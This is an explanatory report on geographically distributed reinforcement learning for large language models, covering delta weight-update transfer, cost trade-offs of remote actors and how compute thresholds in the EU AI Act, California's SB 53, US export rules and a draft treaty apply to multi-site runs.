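NeMo-DCR, AReaL-DTE and PULSE all send only changes, so the large gaps between them must come mostly from how they prepare, deliver and apply the updates. AReaL-DTE, for example, saves memory by running the optimiser's calculation backwards to recover the old weights, and it builds the whole update before sending any of it. NeMo-DCR prepares, delivers and applies updates at the same time. The developers of the fastest system produced these results, and an independent comparison might find smaller gaps.

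For the stress tests, Jiang and colleagues changed 3 or 5 percent of the weights at random, more than they had seen in real training. At 3 percent, the message for a 120-billion-weight model was 5.86 GB instead of 247 GB, and the update took 24.5 seconds instead of 750. They made the largest model, a synthetic one with a trillion weights, by doubling the layers in a 550-billion-weight model. Its updates took 150 to 300 seconds, compared with 87.5 minutes for the full weights, not counting the time to save and load them.

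The projection combines these delivery times with published figures for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, whose rollouts took 12,202 seconds (about 203 minutes) per step. It assumes that the actors wait for each update. If they kept generating during delivery, even an 87.5-minute delivery would fit within one round of rollouts, and most of the predicted speedup would disappear. Faster delivery would still give the actors newer weights.

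Jiang and colleagues also tested recovery by shutting down a randomly chosen group of actors every five steps during 50 steps of training. The average reward was 0.41, the same as in runs that sent the full weights and had no shutdowns. This test used a 30-billion-weight model on a shared network, not a link between distant sites.

### Composer 2

The best commercial example is Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor trained across several regions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. Cursor continued pre-training the model, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. All the weights could change during this stage.

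The job used accelerators in three regions and ordinary processors in four regions. The ordinary processors ran the test environments, each a small virtual computer with the files and tools for one task. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the actors in clusters in the United States and Europe.

After every training step, each part of the learner compressed the difference between its new weights and its previous upload, then put it in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. The actor clusters downloaded these updates separately and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the learner. Training continued while all of this happened. Actors could load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so the later tokens came from a more recent version of the model.

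Cursor says each update is "a handful of gigabytes". At two bytes per weight, the full model would be 2,080 GB. If a handful means 5 GB, an update is about 400 times smaller than the full model, and sending one copy at 10 Gbit/s takes 4 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

This is surprisingly small, given that the encoding in the step-by-step example would produce about 34 GB before compression with 1 percent of the weights changing. The number format may explain part of the difference. Cursor's learner ran the forward pass through the experts in a four-bit format to match the actors, and coarser formats leave more weights unchanged. Cursor also used router replay, so the rollouts may have required sending more data than the weights did.

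Composer 2 improved far more than INTELLECT-2 did. Compared with Kimi K2.5, its score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The extra pre-training contributed to these gains, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning achieved alone or whether distance hurt training. The results still show that a company can greatly improve a very large model while its actors work on two continents.

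### Where the saving shrinks

Raising the learning rate makes the weight updates larger, so more stored weights change and more data must be sent. With PULSE, the data sent was about 130 times smaller than the full model at a learning rate of 0.000001 and 79 times smaller at 0.000003. Developers have little reason to go much higher, because rates above about 0.000005 made reinforcement learning unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. Their analysis assumes an optimiser like Adam, and another optimiser could produce larger weight updates.

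The saving depends just as much on the number format. FP16, another 16-bit format, has gaps eight times smaller than BF16 for most weights, so an update of 0.000001 to a weight near 0.02 would change the stored value 6.6 percent of the time. If the actors used full FP32 weights, almost every update would change the stored value and the saving would disappear.

Storing weights in eight or four bits should reduce the number that change at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky project that about 0.3 percent would change per step in an eight-bit format and 0.15 percent in a four-bit one, but they did not test this. However, such formats often store one scale factor for a whole block of weights, and changing that factor can alter many values at once.

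The message grows quickly as more weights change. If 10 percent change, the uncompressed message is about one-seventh the size of the full model. At 50 percent, it is less than half the size of the full model only if the data also compresses well. On very fast links, preparing even a small message may take more time than it saves. Jiang and colleagues estimate that with 32 accelerators for the learner, sending the full model is quicker above about 200 Gbit/s.

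Pre-training typically uses learning rates around 0.0001, a hundred times higher than in reinforcement learning. For a weight near 0.02, an update of that size changes the stored value 82 percent of the time, so sending only the changed weights would barely reduce the data sent. The 82 percent figure is calculated, not measured, and it could fall late in a run if the developer lowers the learning rate.

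Rounded weights are enough for an actor, but pre-training sites exchange gradients. Many small contributions can add up to a visible change, so a site must postpone them rather than discard them, as Covenant-72B does.

Miahi and Belilovsky applied the same idea to reinforcement learning with several learners. Their method, PULSELoCo, trains copies of the model separately, as DiLoCo does. Each copy sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and saves the rest for the next exchange. With four copies of a 7-billion-weight model, each message shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and final accuracy matched DiLoCo's within the normal variation between runs.

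That 17-fold reduction is relative to DiLoCo with 32-bit numbers. If DiLoCo used four-bit numbers, as Streaming DiLoCo does, its message would be about 3.8 GB, only twice as large as PULSELoCo's. The four copies also ran inside one server, so the test did not measure performance over a slow link. The copies could not train separately for long, because the actors received new weights only after each exchange and the Llama model became unstable with more than four steps between exchanges.

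## What spreading a run saves and what it costs

When actors can work over ordinary connections, a developer can rent accelerators for them wherever they are cheap. In published tests this cut the cost of reinforcement learning by 5 to 37 percent, though the tests used different baselines and counted only accelerator rental. Spreading a run across sites can also make use of idle or older machines, and it gives the largest developers more electricity than one site can supply. But data-transfer charges can easily cancel the savings. At current list prices, sending a full copy of a model with 8 billion weights to a site with eight accelerators after every step would lose money even if those accelerators were free.

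### Accelerators without a fast cluster network

Cloud companies charge extra for servers joined by a fast cluster network, and often rent them only for long periods. Ruan and colleagues, who built AuroraRL, compared the cost of renting 16 accelerators, using prices mostly from January 2026. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip, did about half the work of an H100 in their tests.

| Accelerators | Price per hour | Minimum rental | Link between servers |
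|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s in an AWS cluster | $32 | 24 hours | 3,200 Gbit/s |
| 16 H100s in a Lambda cluster | $38 | 1 week | 3,200 Gbit/s |
| 8 H100s from Hyperbolic, 8 from Hyperstack | $27 | 1 hour | 1 Gbit/s |
| 8 H100s from Hyperbolic, 8 A100s from Lambda | $26 | 1 hour | 1 Gbit/s |

The minimum rental period can matter more than the hourly price. A 48-hour experiment costs $1,296 on the 16 H100s from two providers, while the shortest rental of the Lambda cluster costs $6,384.

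For the 8-billion-weight model, AuroraRL used four H100s for the learner and eight A100s for the actors, at $15.88 an hour, and processed about 3.60 million tokens per dollar. A single cluster of eight H100s would cost $19.92 an hour and process 2.99 million tokens per dollar, so AuroraRL processed 1.21 times as many tokens for the same money. For a 14-billion-weight model, it processed 1.59 times as many. As in the earlier speed comparison, Ruan and colleagues calculated the single-site speeds instead of measuring them.

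The higher figure comes mostly from rounding. AuroraRL's accelerators for the larger model were equivalent to about 12 H100s, but the provider rents its clusters in blocks of eight. The baseline therefore includes the cost of 16 H100s but the output of only 12. If a developer could rent exactly 12 at the same price per chip, AuroraRL's advantage would fall to about 1.19.

Only about half of the saving at 8 billion weights comes from the actors, where eight A100s at roughly $1 an hour each replace four H100s that cost $2.49 an hour each in the cluster. The other half comes from the learner, whose four H100s fit in one server and so don't need the cluster network. A learner spread over several servers would need that network, which would add to the cost.

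ECHO-2 ran its actors on RTX 5090s, which are cheaper gaming GPUs, and its learner on four A100s. The baseline, a system called VERL, ran both on eight A100s. In May 2026, Song and colleagues priced an RTX 5090 at $0.35 an hour on the marketplace vast.ai and an A100 at $3.06 an hour on Google Cloud. ECHO-2 brought an 8-billion-weight model to the same accuracy on maths problems as VERL for 33.3 to 36.3 percent less. Part of this saving comes from the choice of provider, since the A100 price is higher than Ruan and colleagues paid for a faster H100 in a cluster.

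In a 100-step run with QwQ-32B, ECHO-2 cost $1,826, only 4.6 percent less than the $1,914 for Prime-RL, Prime Intellect's software, which already separates the actors from the learner. Both systems used eight H100s for the learner. ECHO-2 replaced ten H100 actors, at $2.90 an hour each, with 76 RTX 5090s, which reduced the actors' rent from $29.00 to $26.60 an hour. The ten H100s would have been cheaper at $2.49 an hour each.

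### Idle and older machines

Renting older accelerators can save too little to make up for their lower output. In the price list above, replacing eight H100s with A100s saves only $1 an hour and cuts output by about a quarter. Older chips make more sense for a company that already owns them. Epoch AI names the reuse of older hardware as one reason Google DeepMind and Meta study low-communication training.

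Mixed hardware also needs careful scheduling. When Ruan and colleagues combined A100s with slower L40s, assigning each actor work in proportion to its speed, rather than in equal shares, raised throughput by 26 to 36 percent.

Using idle personal computers for training costs their owners little more than electricity. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a July 2026 post from Pluralis Research, describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries were the actors and a single NVIDIA B200 in a data centre was the learner. The run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million paper abstracts. The model's accuracy on questions held back from training rose from 29 to 63 percent over 444 updates. The post is the company's own account of the run and doesn't compare costs.

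The Macs stored the weights as eight-bit numbers, which took up 9 GB. The learner published a new version about every ten minutes and sent only the changed values, typically 82 MB. A Mac with an M4 Pro chip, working on 64 attempts at a time, finished about 485 an hour. Working on 128 at a time produced more tokens per second but no more finished attempts per hour. Each batch also took 978 seconds instead of 486, so the attempts were older when they reached the learner.

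Thirteen or fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy. A training step took about 140 seconds, and in three out of four steps the learner waited less than two seconds for data. However, the learner could use each rollout up to three times, and on average 49 percent of a batch had already been used. Using only fresh rollouts would have taken about twice as many Macs.

Memory limits this approach, because every Mac has to hold the whole model. Miahi's own MacBook, with 18 GB, could handle eight attempts at a time but crashed at 16. Miahi reports that the lack of fast links had no notable effect. The short waiting times show that the links did not slow the learner, but without a matching run on data-centre actors, we can't tell whether the model learned as well as it would have with them.

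### Electricity from many sites

For the largest developers, the main benefit is access to power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) sketches a 10 GW training run. Nobody has attempted such a run. The plan places data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Together, the data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4.

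The study assumes ordinary synchronous pre-training, which is the hardest case for the network. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each training step takes about 4.8 seconds. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites must combine their gradients within a quarter of a second. Links of 6 million Gbit/s could send them in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal would take another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

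| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of accelerators | $150 billion |

The network therefore adds less than half a percent to the cost of construction, and less than 0.2 percent to the cost of construction and accelerators combined. These estimates are probably too low because they leave out the optical transceivers that send and receive the light. The design needs about 345,000 transceivers, which would add about $3.5 billion at a hypothetical $10,000 each.

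Actual spending also suggests a higher figure. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Those deals may cover much more than one training network. But even $10 billion would be only about 4 percent of the $240 billion for buildings and accelerators, so the study's main conclusion still holds.

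Spreading a run across sites gives a developer earlier access to power, though not necessarily cheaper power. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the US grid take over 55 months to process. It also cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That spare capacity is spread over many places, which favours smaller sites.

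Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. A dispersed run has more links that can fail and needs more complicated software to save and coordinate its work. The company must also obtain permits and find skilled workers in many places. A dispersed network might also be unable to support a future training method that needs much more communication, which a single campus could handle. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about 1 GW, and dispersed networks for runs above 10 GW.

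### What dispersal adds to the bill

Cloud companies usually charge customers to send data out but not to bring it in. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) puts Amazon's price for sending data to the internet at $0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB a month, falling to $0.05 above 150 TB. Transfers between Amazon's US regions cost about $0.02 per GB. Google Cloud's *Virtual Private Cloud pricing* lists $0.12 per GiB (slightly more than a GB) from North America to Europe, falling to $0.085 above 10 TiB.

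A developer can sometimes avoid these charges. Pluralis distributed its updates through a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Its Macs downloaded about 230 GB of weights during the run, which would have cost about $21 at Amazon's highest rate.

The cost comparison between ECHO-2 and Prime-RL leaves out transfer charges. At $0.09 per GB, ECHO-2's $88 saving would pay for sending about 980 GB, or roughly 15 full copies of QwQ-32B's weights. The 100-step run would have needed 50 copies even if only one were sent every other step. ECHO-2's actors forward the weights to one another, which reduces the load on the learner's connection, but at least one copy of each version must still leave the learner's site.

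Distance also wastes some rollouts. ECHO-2 discards rollouts that exceed its staleness limit, and AuroraRL stops giving work to an actor that falls more than one version behind. If the learner discards 10 percent of the rollouts, each one it keeps costs 11 percent more.

Cloud providers also tend to take back cheaper machines more often. They sell "spot" capacity at a discount but can reclaim it at short notice, typically after a few hours. In one of AuroraRL's tests, Google reclaimed one of four spot actors, and throughput fell from about 13,400 tokens per second to 4,700. It soon recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with the three remaining actors, and returned to its original level once a replacement joined. Even with the discount, spot machines can cost more than ordinary ones from another provider. Ruan and colleagues put 16 spot H100s on Google Cloud at about $64 an hour, more than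 twice the price of the 16 ordinary H100s from two smaller providers.

ECHO-2 covers failures by renting about 10 percent more actors than it needs. In a test without this reserve, losing one of eight actors reduced throughput by 12.5 to 16.5 percent, and a replacement took four to five minutes to restore it.

Every site also needs its own copy of the model. Groups of actors in a single building hold separate copies too, so spreading them across sites adds to the cost mainly when the sites are small. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 2,000 GB of memory just to hold its weights, which takes 11 accelerators with 192 GB each. A small site would pay for all this memory but produce relatively few rollouts with it.

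None of these comparisons includes the cost of staff and security, which is harder to estimate. More sites mean more equipment to maintain and more places from which someone could steal the weights. Miahi acknowledges that Pluralis's software does not yet stop a participant from taking the full model. This doesn't matter if the developer plans to publish the weights, but a company that wants to keep its weights secret can't use volunteers' computers.

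### When a remote site breaks even

Suppose a developer can either keep its actors in the learner's cluster or rent *N* accelerators at a remote site. The remote site is cheaper when

*N* × *s* > *p* × *V* × *k* + *F*

Here *s* is the hourly saving per remote accelerator, *p* is the transfer price per GB, *V* is the size of each update in GB, *k* is the number of updates per hour, and *F* is the hourly cost of staff, security and anything else the extra site needs. The saving per accelerator is

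*s* = (1 − *w*) × *a* − *r*

where *r* is the remote accelerator's hourly rent, *a* is the cost of doing the same work in the learner's cluster, and *w* is the share of remote rollouts that the learner discards.

Most of the numbers come from AuroraRL's 8-billion-weight run. A remote A100 costs about $1 an hour and does the work of half a cluster H100, and that half costs about $1.25 an hour. If the learner discards nothing, *s* is $0.25. Five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, so *k* is about 58. An update is 15.6 GB if the learner sends all the weights and 0.202 GB if it sends only the changes. The table leaves out *F* and assumes one copy per site, a link fast enough to maintain this pace, and a learner that grows with the number of actors to keep step time constant.

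| Transfer price per GB | Full weights: charge per hour | A100s needed to break even | Changes only: charge per hour | A100s needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.09 (Amazon to the internet, first 10 TB a month) | $81.79 | 328 | $1.06 | 5 |
| $0.05 (above 150 TB a month) | $45.44 | 182 | $0.59 | 3 |
| $0.02 (between Amazon's US regions) | $18.17 | 73 | $0.24 | 1 |

AuroraRL's eight remote A100s save about $2 an hour in rent. Sending the full weights would cost at least $18 an hour, more than the $10 an hour the developer would save even if the A100s were free. Sending only the changes to the weights, at $0.09 per GB, costs $1.06 an hour and leaves a saving of 94 cents an hour.

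That margin is small. If the learner discarded 10 percent of the rollouts, *s* would fall by half and the eight A100s would no longer break even. If the extra site needed $10 of staff time an hour, the break-even point at $0.09 per GB would rise from 5 A100s to 45. At Amazon's highest rate, transfer charges would add 7 percent to AuroraRL's bill and reduce its advantage from 1.21 to about 1.13. Ruan and colleagues call these charges negligible, and their providers may charge less than Amazon's highest rate.

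The transfer charge depends on the number of sites, not on how many accelerators each one has, so it is easier to break even with one large remote site than with several small ones. Longer rollouts also lower the hourly charge, because new weights are sent less often. If a trillion-weight model needed new weights only every 203 minutes, as in the earlier projection based on Kimi K2, sending all 2,000 GB at $0.09 per GB would cost about $53 an hour, less than the $82 for the 8-billion-weight model. A site running the larger model would also have many more accelerators to spread the cost over.

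### Who gains, and what they still have to pay for

Small laboratories have the most to gain from cheaper rent and short rentals. They can combine accelerators from several providers for a few days, and their learners may fit in one server. Sending only the changed weights makes this practical for small models with short steps.

Volunteer networks gain hardware they could not afford to rent. Miahi estimates that Pluralis's software could reach about 8 GW of idle consumer hardware, made up of 3 GW of NVIDIA GPUs and 5 GW of Apple chips. These figures measure electrical power, which is a poor guide to how much training the hardware could do. The owners would also have to agree to take part, and their computers would need enough memory for their share of the work.

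Large developers have less reason to use such hardware because, as Epoch AI points out, they can afford to build more efficient data centres. They benefit instead from the extra power. Cursor, which rented its actors from another company, is between these two cases.

Cheaper actors don't reduce the cost of the learner. At Song and colleagues' prices, a training step cost $10.26 on the synchronous baseline's eight A100s, while the four A100s of ECHO-2's learner alone cost $5.55 per step. Even with free actors, ECHO-2 could have saved at most 46 percent, and it saved about a third. In the run with QwQ-32B, the learner accounted for 47 percent of ECHO-2's cost.

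The comparisons also leave out the cost of the base model. INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2's largest test both started with QwQ-32B, Composer 2 started with Kimi K2.5, and the Macs helped train a model from Liquid AI. In each case, another developer had already paid for most or all of the pre-training. For a company that trains its own base model, the saving is a much smaller share of the total. If rollouts make up a quarter of a run's total cost and become 30 percent cheaper, the total falls by only 7.5 percent. A small laboratory can avoid most pre-training costs by downloading a published model, but it then depends on other developers continuing to release good ones.

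## What the law counts when a run spans several sites

A company that rents actors abroad and starts from another developer's model can still have legal duties of its own. Whether the main laws in force apply depends on the total computation used to train a model or on the developer's revenue, so moving accelerators to another country makes no difference. It matters much more whether the computation used to generate rollouts counts. Under the European Union's rules it probably does, and this alone can make a company responsible for a model that someone else pre-trained.

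### Four kinds of legal test

| What the rule measures | Example | Does the location of the machines matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's total training compute | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | No |
| A cluster's capacity | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Yes, if the definition requires a single data centre |
| A chip's performance or link speed | US export rules | The country that receives the chip matters, but the distance to other chips does not |
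| A developer's revenue | The stricter duties in SB 53 | No |

A law can combine these tests. California, for example, looks first at a model's compute and then at its developer's revenue.

### An example run

Suppose a company in California downloads a model with 100 billion weights, which another developer trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company improves the model with 60 days of reinforcement learning. It runs the learner in the United States and rents actors from three cloud providers, two in Canada and one in Japan. The company has annual revenue of $600 million and plans to sell the finished model in the EU.

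The company can estimate its compute with a formula that EU guidelines recommend:

compute = number of accelerators × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

All the accelerators are NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The actors have lower utilisation because they often wait for memory.

| Site | Accelerators | Utilisation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, United States | 600 | 40% | 1.23 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
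| Actors, first Canadian site | 2,400 | 20% | 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Actors, second Canadian site | 1,800 | 20% | 1.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Actors, Japan | 1,200 | 20% | 1.23 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 6,000 | | 6.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The actors use 4.5 times as much compute as the learner, the same ratio as in INTELLECT-2.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

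The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere. A cloud company that only rents out accelerators is not the provider, so the Californian company cannot pass its duties to the sites in Canada and Japan. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a company that keeps its model in-house may still be bound by the law.

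The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
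| Training any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Training a separate reward model or value function |
| | Failed experiments whose results the developer discarded |

The Commission's rules on counting do not mention rollouts, but the most reasonable reading is that generating them counts. A rollout is text that a model generates for use in training, and developers rarely publish their rollouts, so the rule on synthetic data fits closely. The general rule also supports this reading, because the learner cannot improve the model without rollouts.

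How the law treats discarded data is especially important for reinforcement learning. The Commission says that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. In the example run, the actors generate about 28 trillion tokens at two FLOP per weight per token, while the learner trains on only about 2 trillion of them at six FLOP per weight per token. If the company counted only the rollouts it kept, its total would fall from 6.77 × 10²⁴ to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

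The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, but does not say whether running one to score rollouts counts. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a company cannot reduce its total by counting each eight-bit operation as half.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models took effect, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

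The threshold may change, since the Commission can adjust it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

### When another developer made the base model

A company that modifies someone else's model does not automatically become its provider. The European Commission's test, which is indicative rather than fixed, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold.

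In the example, a third of the original compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The learner used 1.23 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the whole run used 6.77 × 10²⁴, so the Californian company becomes a provider only if rollouts count. Because the base model was already above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. If rollouts count, the company must therefore meet the obligations for models with systemic risk, although its documentation need only cover its own changes.

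The answer is less clear for a smaller base model, because the Commission defines training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The learner's work clearly qualifies, but generating rollouts arguably does not, because it produces data for an update but no gradients.

Suppose the base model had used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. On the narrow definition, the learner's 1.23 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a third of that (2.7 × 10²⁴), so it would not make the company a provider. But the broader definition applies when assessing whether a model has systemic risk, and it would put the finished model's total at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. The company that took the model over the threshold might therefore not be its provider. The Commission could close this gap by stating that rollouts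 count in both calculations.

When many volunteers contribute to one model, the Commission says that the project's coordinator is usually the provider, though it decides case by case. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the systemic-risk threshold but above the Commission's indicative minimum of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model. If its coordinator placed it on the EU market, some duties would probably apply. A suitable open-source licence would remove several of them, including technical documentation, but the coordinator would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

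### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The statute lists reinforcement learning as one of those later stages.

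California's law does not say whether generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning for this purpose. The more natural reading includes it, because it is a necessary step and often the largest one. But the law has no equivalent of the Commission's example about discarded samples, so developers have less guidance on rollouts that never reach the learner.

The example model, at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, is well below California's threshold. With a base model of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be about 1.02 × 10²⁶ with rollouts and 9.6 × 10²⁵ without them, so whether the law covered the model would again depend on whether rollouts counted.

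Even then, the company might not count as a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines by the computing power that the developer has used, or intends to use, to train the model. The Californian company used only 6.77 × 10²⁴ operations, and another developer used the rest. The definition of a covered model includes computing power used for later modifications as well as for the original run, which could support counting both developers' work together. A court or regulator would have to decide.

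Revenue determines how much a covered developer must do. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* puts the threshold for a "large frontier developer" at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by placing its actors in a foreign subsidiary. The example company has revenue above $500 million but no duties as a large frontier developer, because its model is too small.

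New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois's SB 315 includes a revenue test. Moving the actors abroad would not affect either measure. A developer would still need to check each state's wording on later training before relying on California's count.

### Two US rules based on links

The revoked US order, Executive Order 14110, defined a reportable cluster partly by geography. Its machines had to sit in a single data centre, be connected by links of over 100 Gbit/s, and have a combined capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the peak capacity of about 101,000 H100 accelerators.

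A company with 120,000 H100s in one well-connected data centre would have had to report them. If it had put 60,000 in Wisconsin and 60,000 in Atlanta, neither site would have reached the threshold, however fast the fibre between them. The example run's largest site, with 2,400 accelerators, would have been far below the threshold.

Dividing the machines did not avoid the order entirely, because a separate rule required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the capacity threshold could perform that many in under 12 days at full speed. Ansari says the order showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade it.

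The US export rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a performance limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. The company then produced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same computing performance but links of only 400 GB/s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed condition, relied on processing performance instead, and added a test of performance relative to chip size. The main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input. The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the new limit of 4,800. Its slower links therefore no longer exempted it.

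The change matters for reinforcement learning because actors, which generate rollouts, need little bandwidth. An actor for an 8-billion-weight model can manage with 36 Mbit/s, while the A800's link speed is 400 GB/s, or 3,200 Gbit/s. Limiting link speed therefore did little to stop a buyer from using such chips as actors. A limit on processing performance affects both actors and learners.

An exporter must know which country and customer will receive a chip, but the rules do not depend on which other sites the chip later works with. Renting is a harder case because a customer can use a chip remotely without importing it. Ansari notes that US officials have proposed extending the restrictions to cloud services that offer equivalent access.

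### A proposal that counts linked sites together

Some researchers want limits that would apply however a developer arranged its machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. No government has adopted the draft, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

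| Training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned for further training of a finished model, including any model that predates the treaty |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned for all training |

The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from experience it generates itself. The definition refers to the whole computational process that optimises the weights, which suggests that rollouts count, although the draft does not mention them. The treaty would ban the example company's run whether or not they count, because its learner alone used 12 times the 10²³ limit.

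The draft also requires states to monitor any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one group if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, their servers have links totalling more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers reinforcement learning over slow links. For example, a small laboratory might have eight H100s for its learner and eight at each of three actor sites, with only 0.1 Gbit/s between them. No site would exceed the limit and the links would be too slow to meet the second condition, but the state would still have to monitor the 32 chips as one group because they work on the same run.

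The 1,280 GB memory limit covers groups of cheaper chips. ECHO-2's largest test used 76 RTX 5090s with 32 GB each, or 2,432 GB together, so they would count as a covered cluster even though they communicated over a wide-area network.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because so few chips train slowly. Using eight-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But at the same rate, an unmonitored group of 16 could pass the limit for further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, in about 73 days. This is a weakness in a treaty meant to restrain reinforcement learning on published models, although lower utilisation during rollouts would lengthen the time.

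To apply the workload condition, someone would also have to discover that separate small sites were working together. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects such a treaty to need further restrictions if developers learn to train dangerous models across clusters that are each small enough to be permitted.

### Who reports, and whose records they need

The table applies each rule to the Californian company's run, assuming that rollouts count.

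| Rule | Does it cover the run? | Who reports what | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through the one-third test | The company reports its compute and how it estimated it | European Commission |
| SB 53 | No, the model is below 10²⁶ | Nothing | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, the model is below 10²⁶ | Nothing | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No, every site and the model were too small | Nothing | None |
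| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Yes, and bans it | A state that discovers the run must report and halt it | The treaty's technical body |

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, it may have to report before training ends. The company gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, here 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before selling the model.

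If its model were large enough for SB 53 and it qualified as a large frontier developer, the company would also have to publish a safety framework on its website, and a report there before releasing each new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). It would also have to send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services.

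Under the treaty draft, a smaller run that needed approval would involve several states. Each state must report runs by organisations in its jurisdiction and register the covered clusters on its territory. The article on training does not specify which state should report a run that uses machines in three countries, or which should add up the compute. The draft also requires inspectors to be present at "the training facility", which is hard to apply to a run with four sites.

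For the EU estimate, the Californian company has to combine records from all its sites. No cloud provider's machines performed more than 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the 5 × 10²⁴ threshold, so no provider could tell from its own records that the run had crossed the threshold. If the company left out either Canadian site, its total would fall below the threshold.

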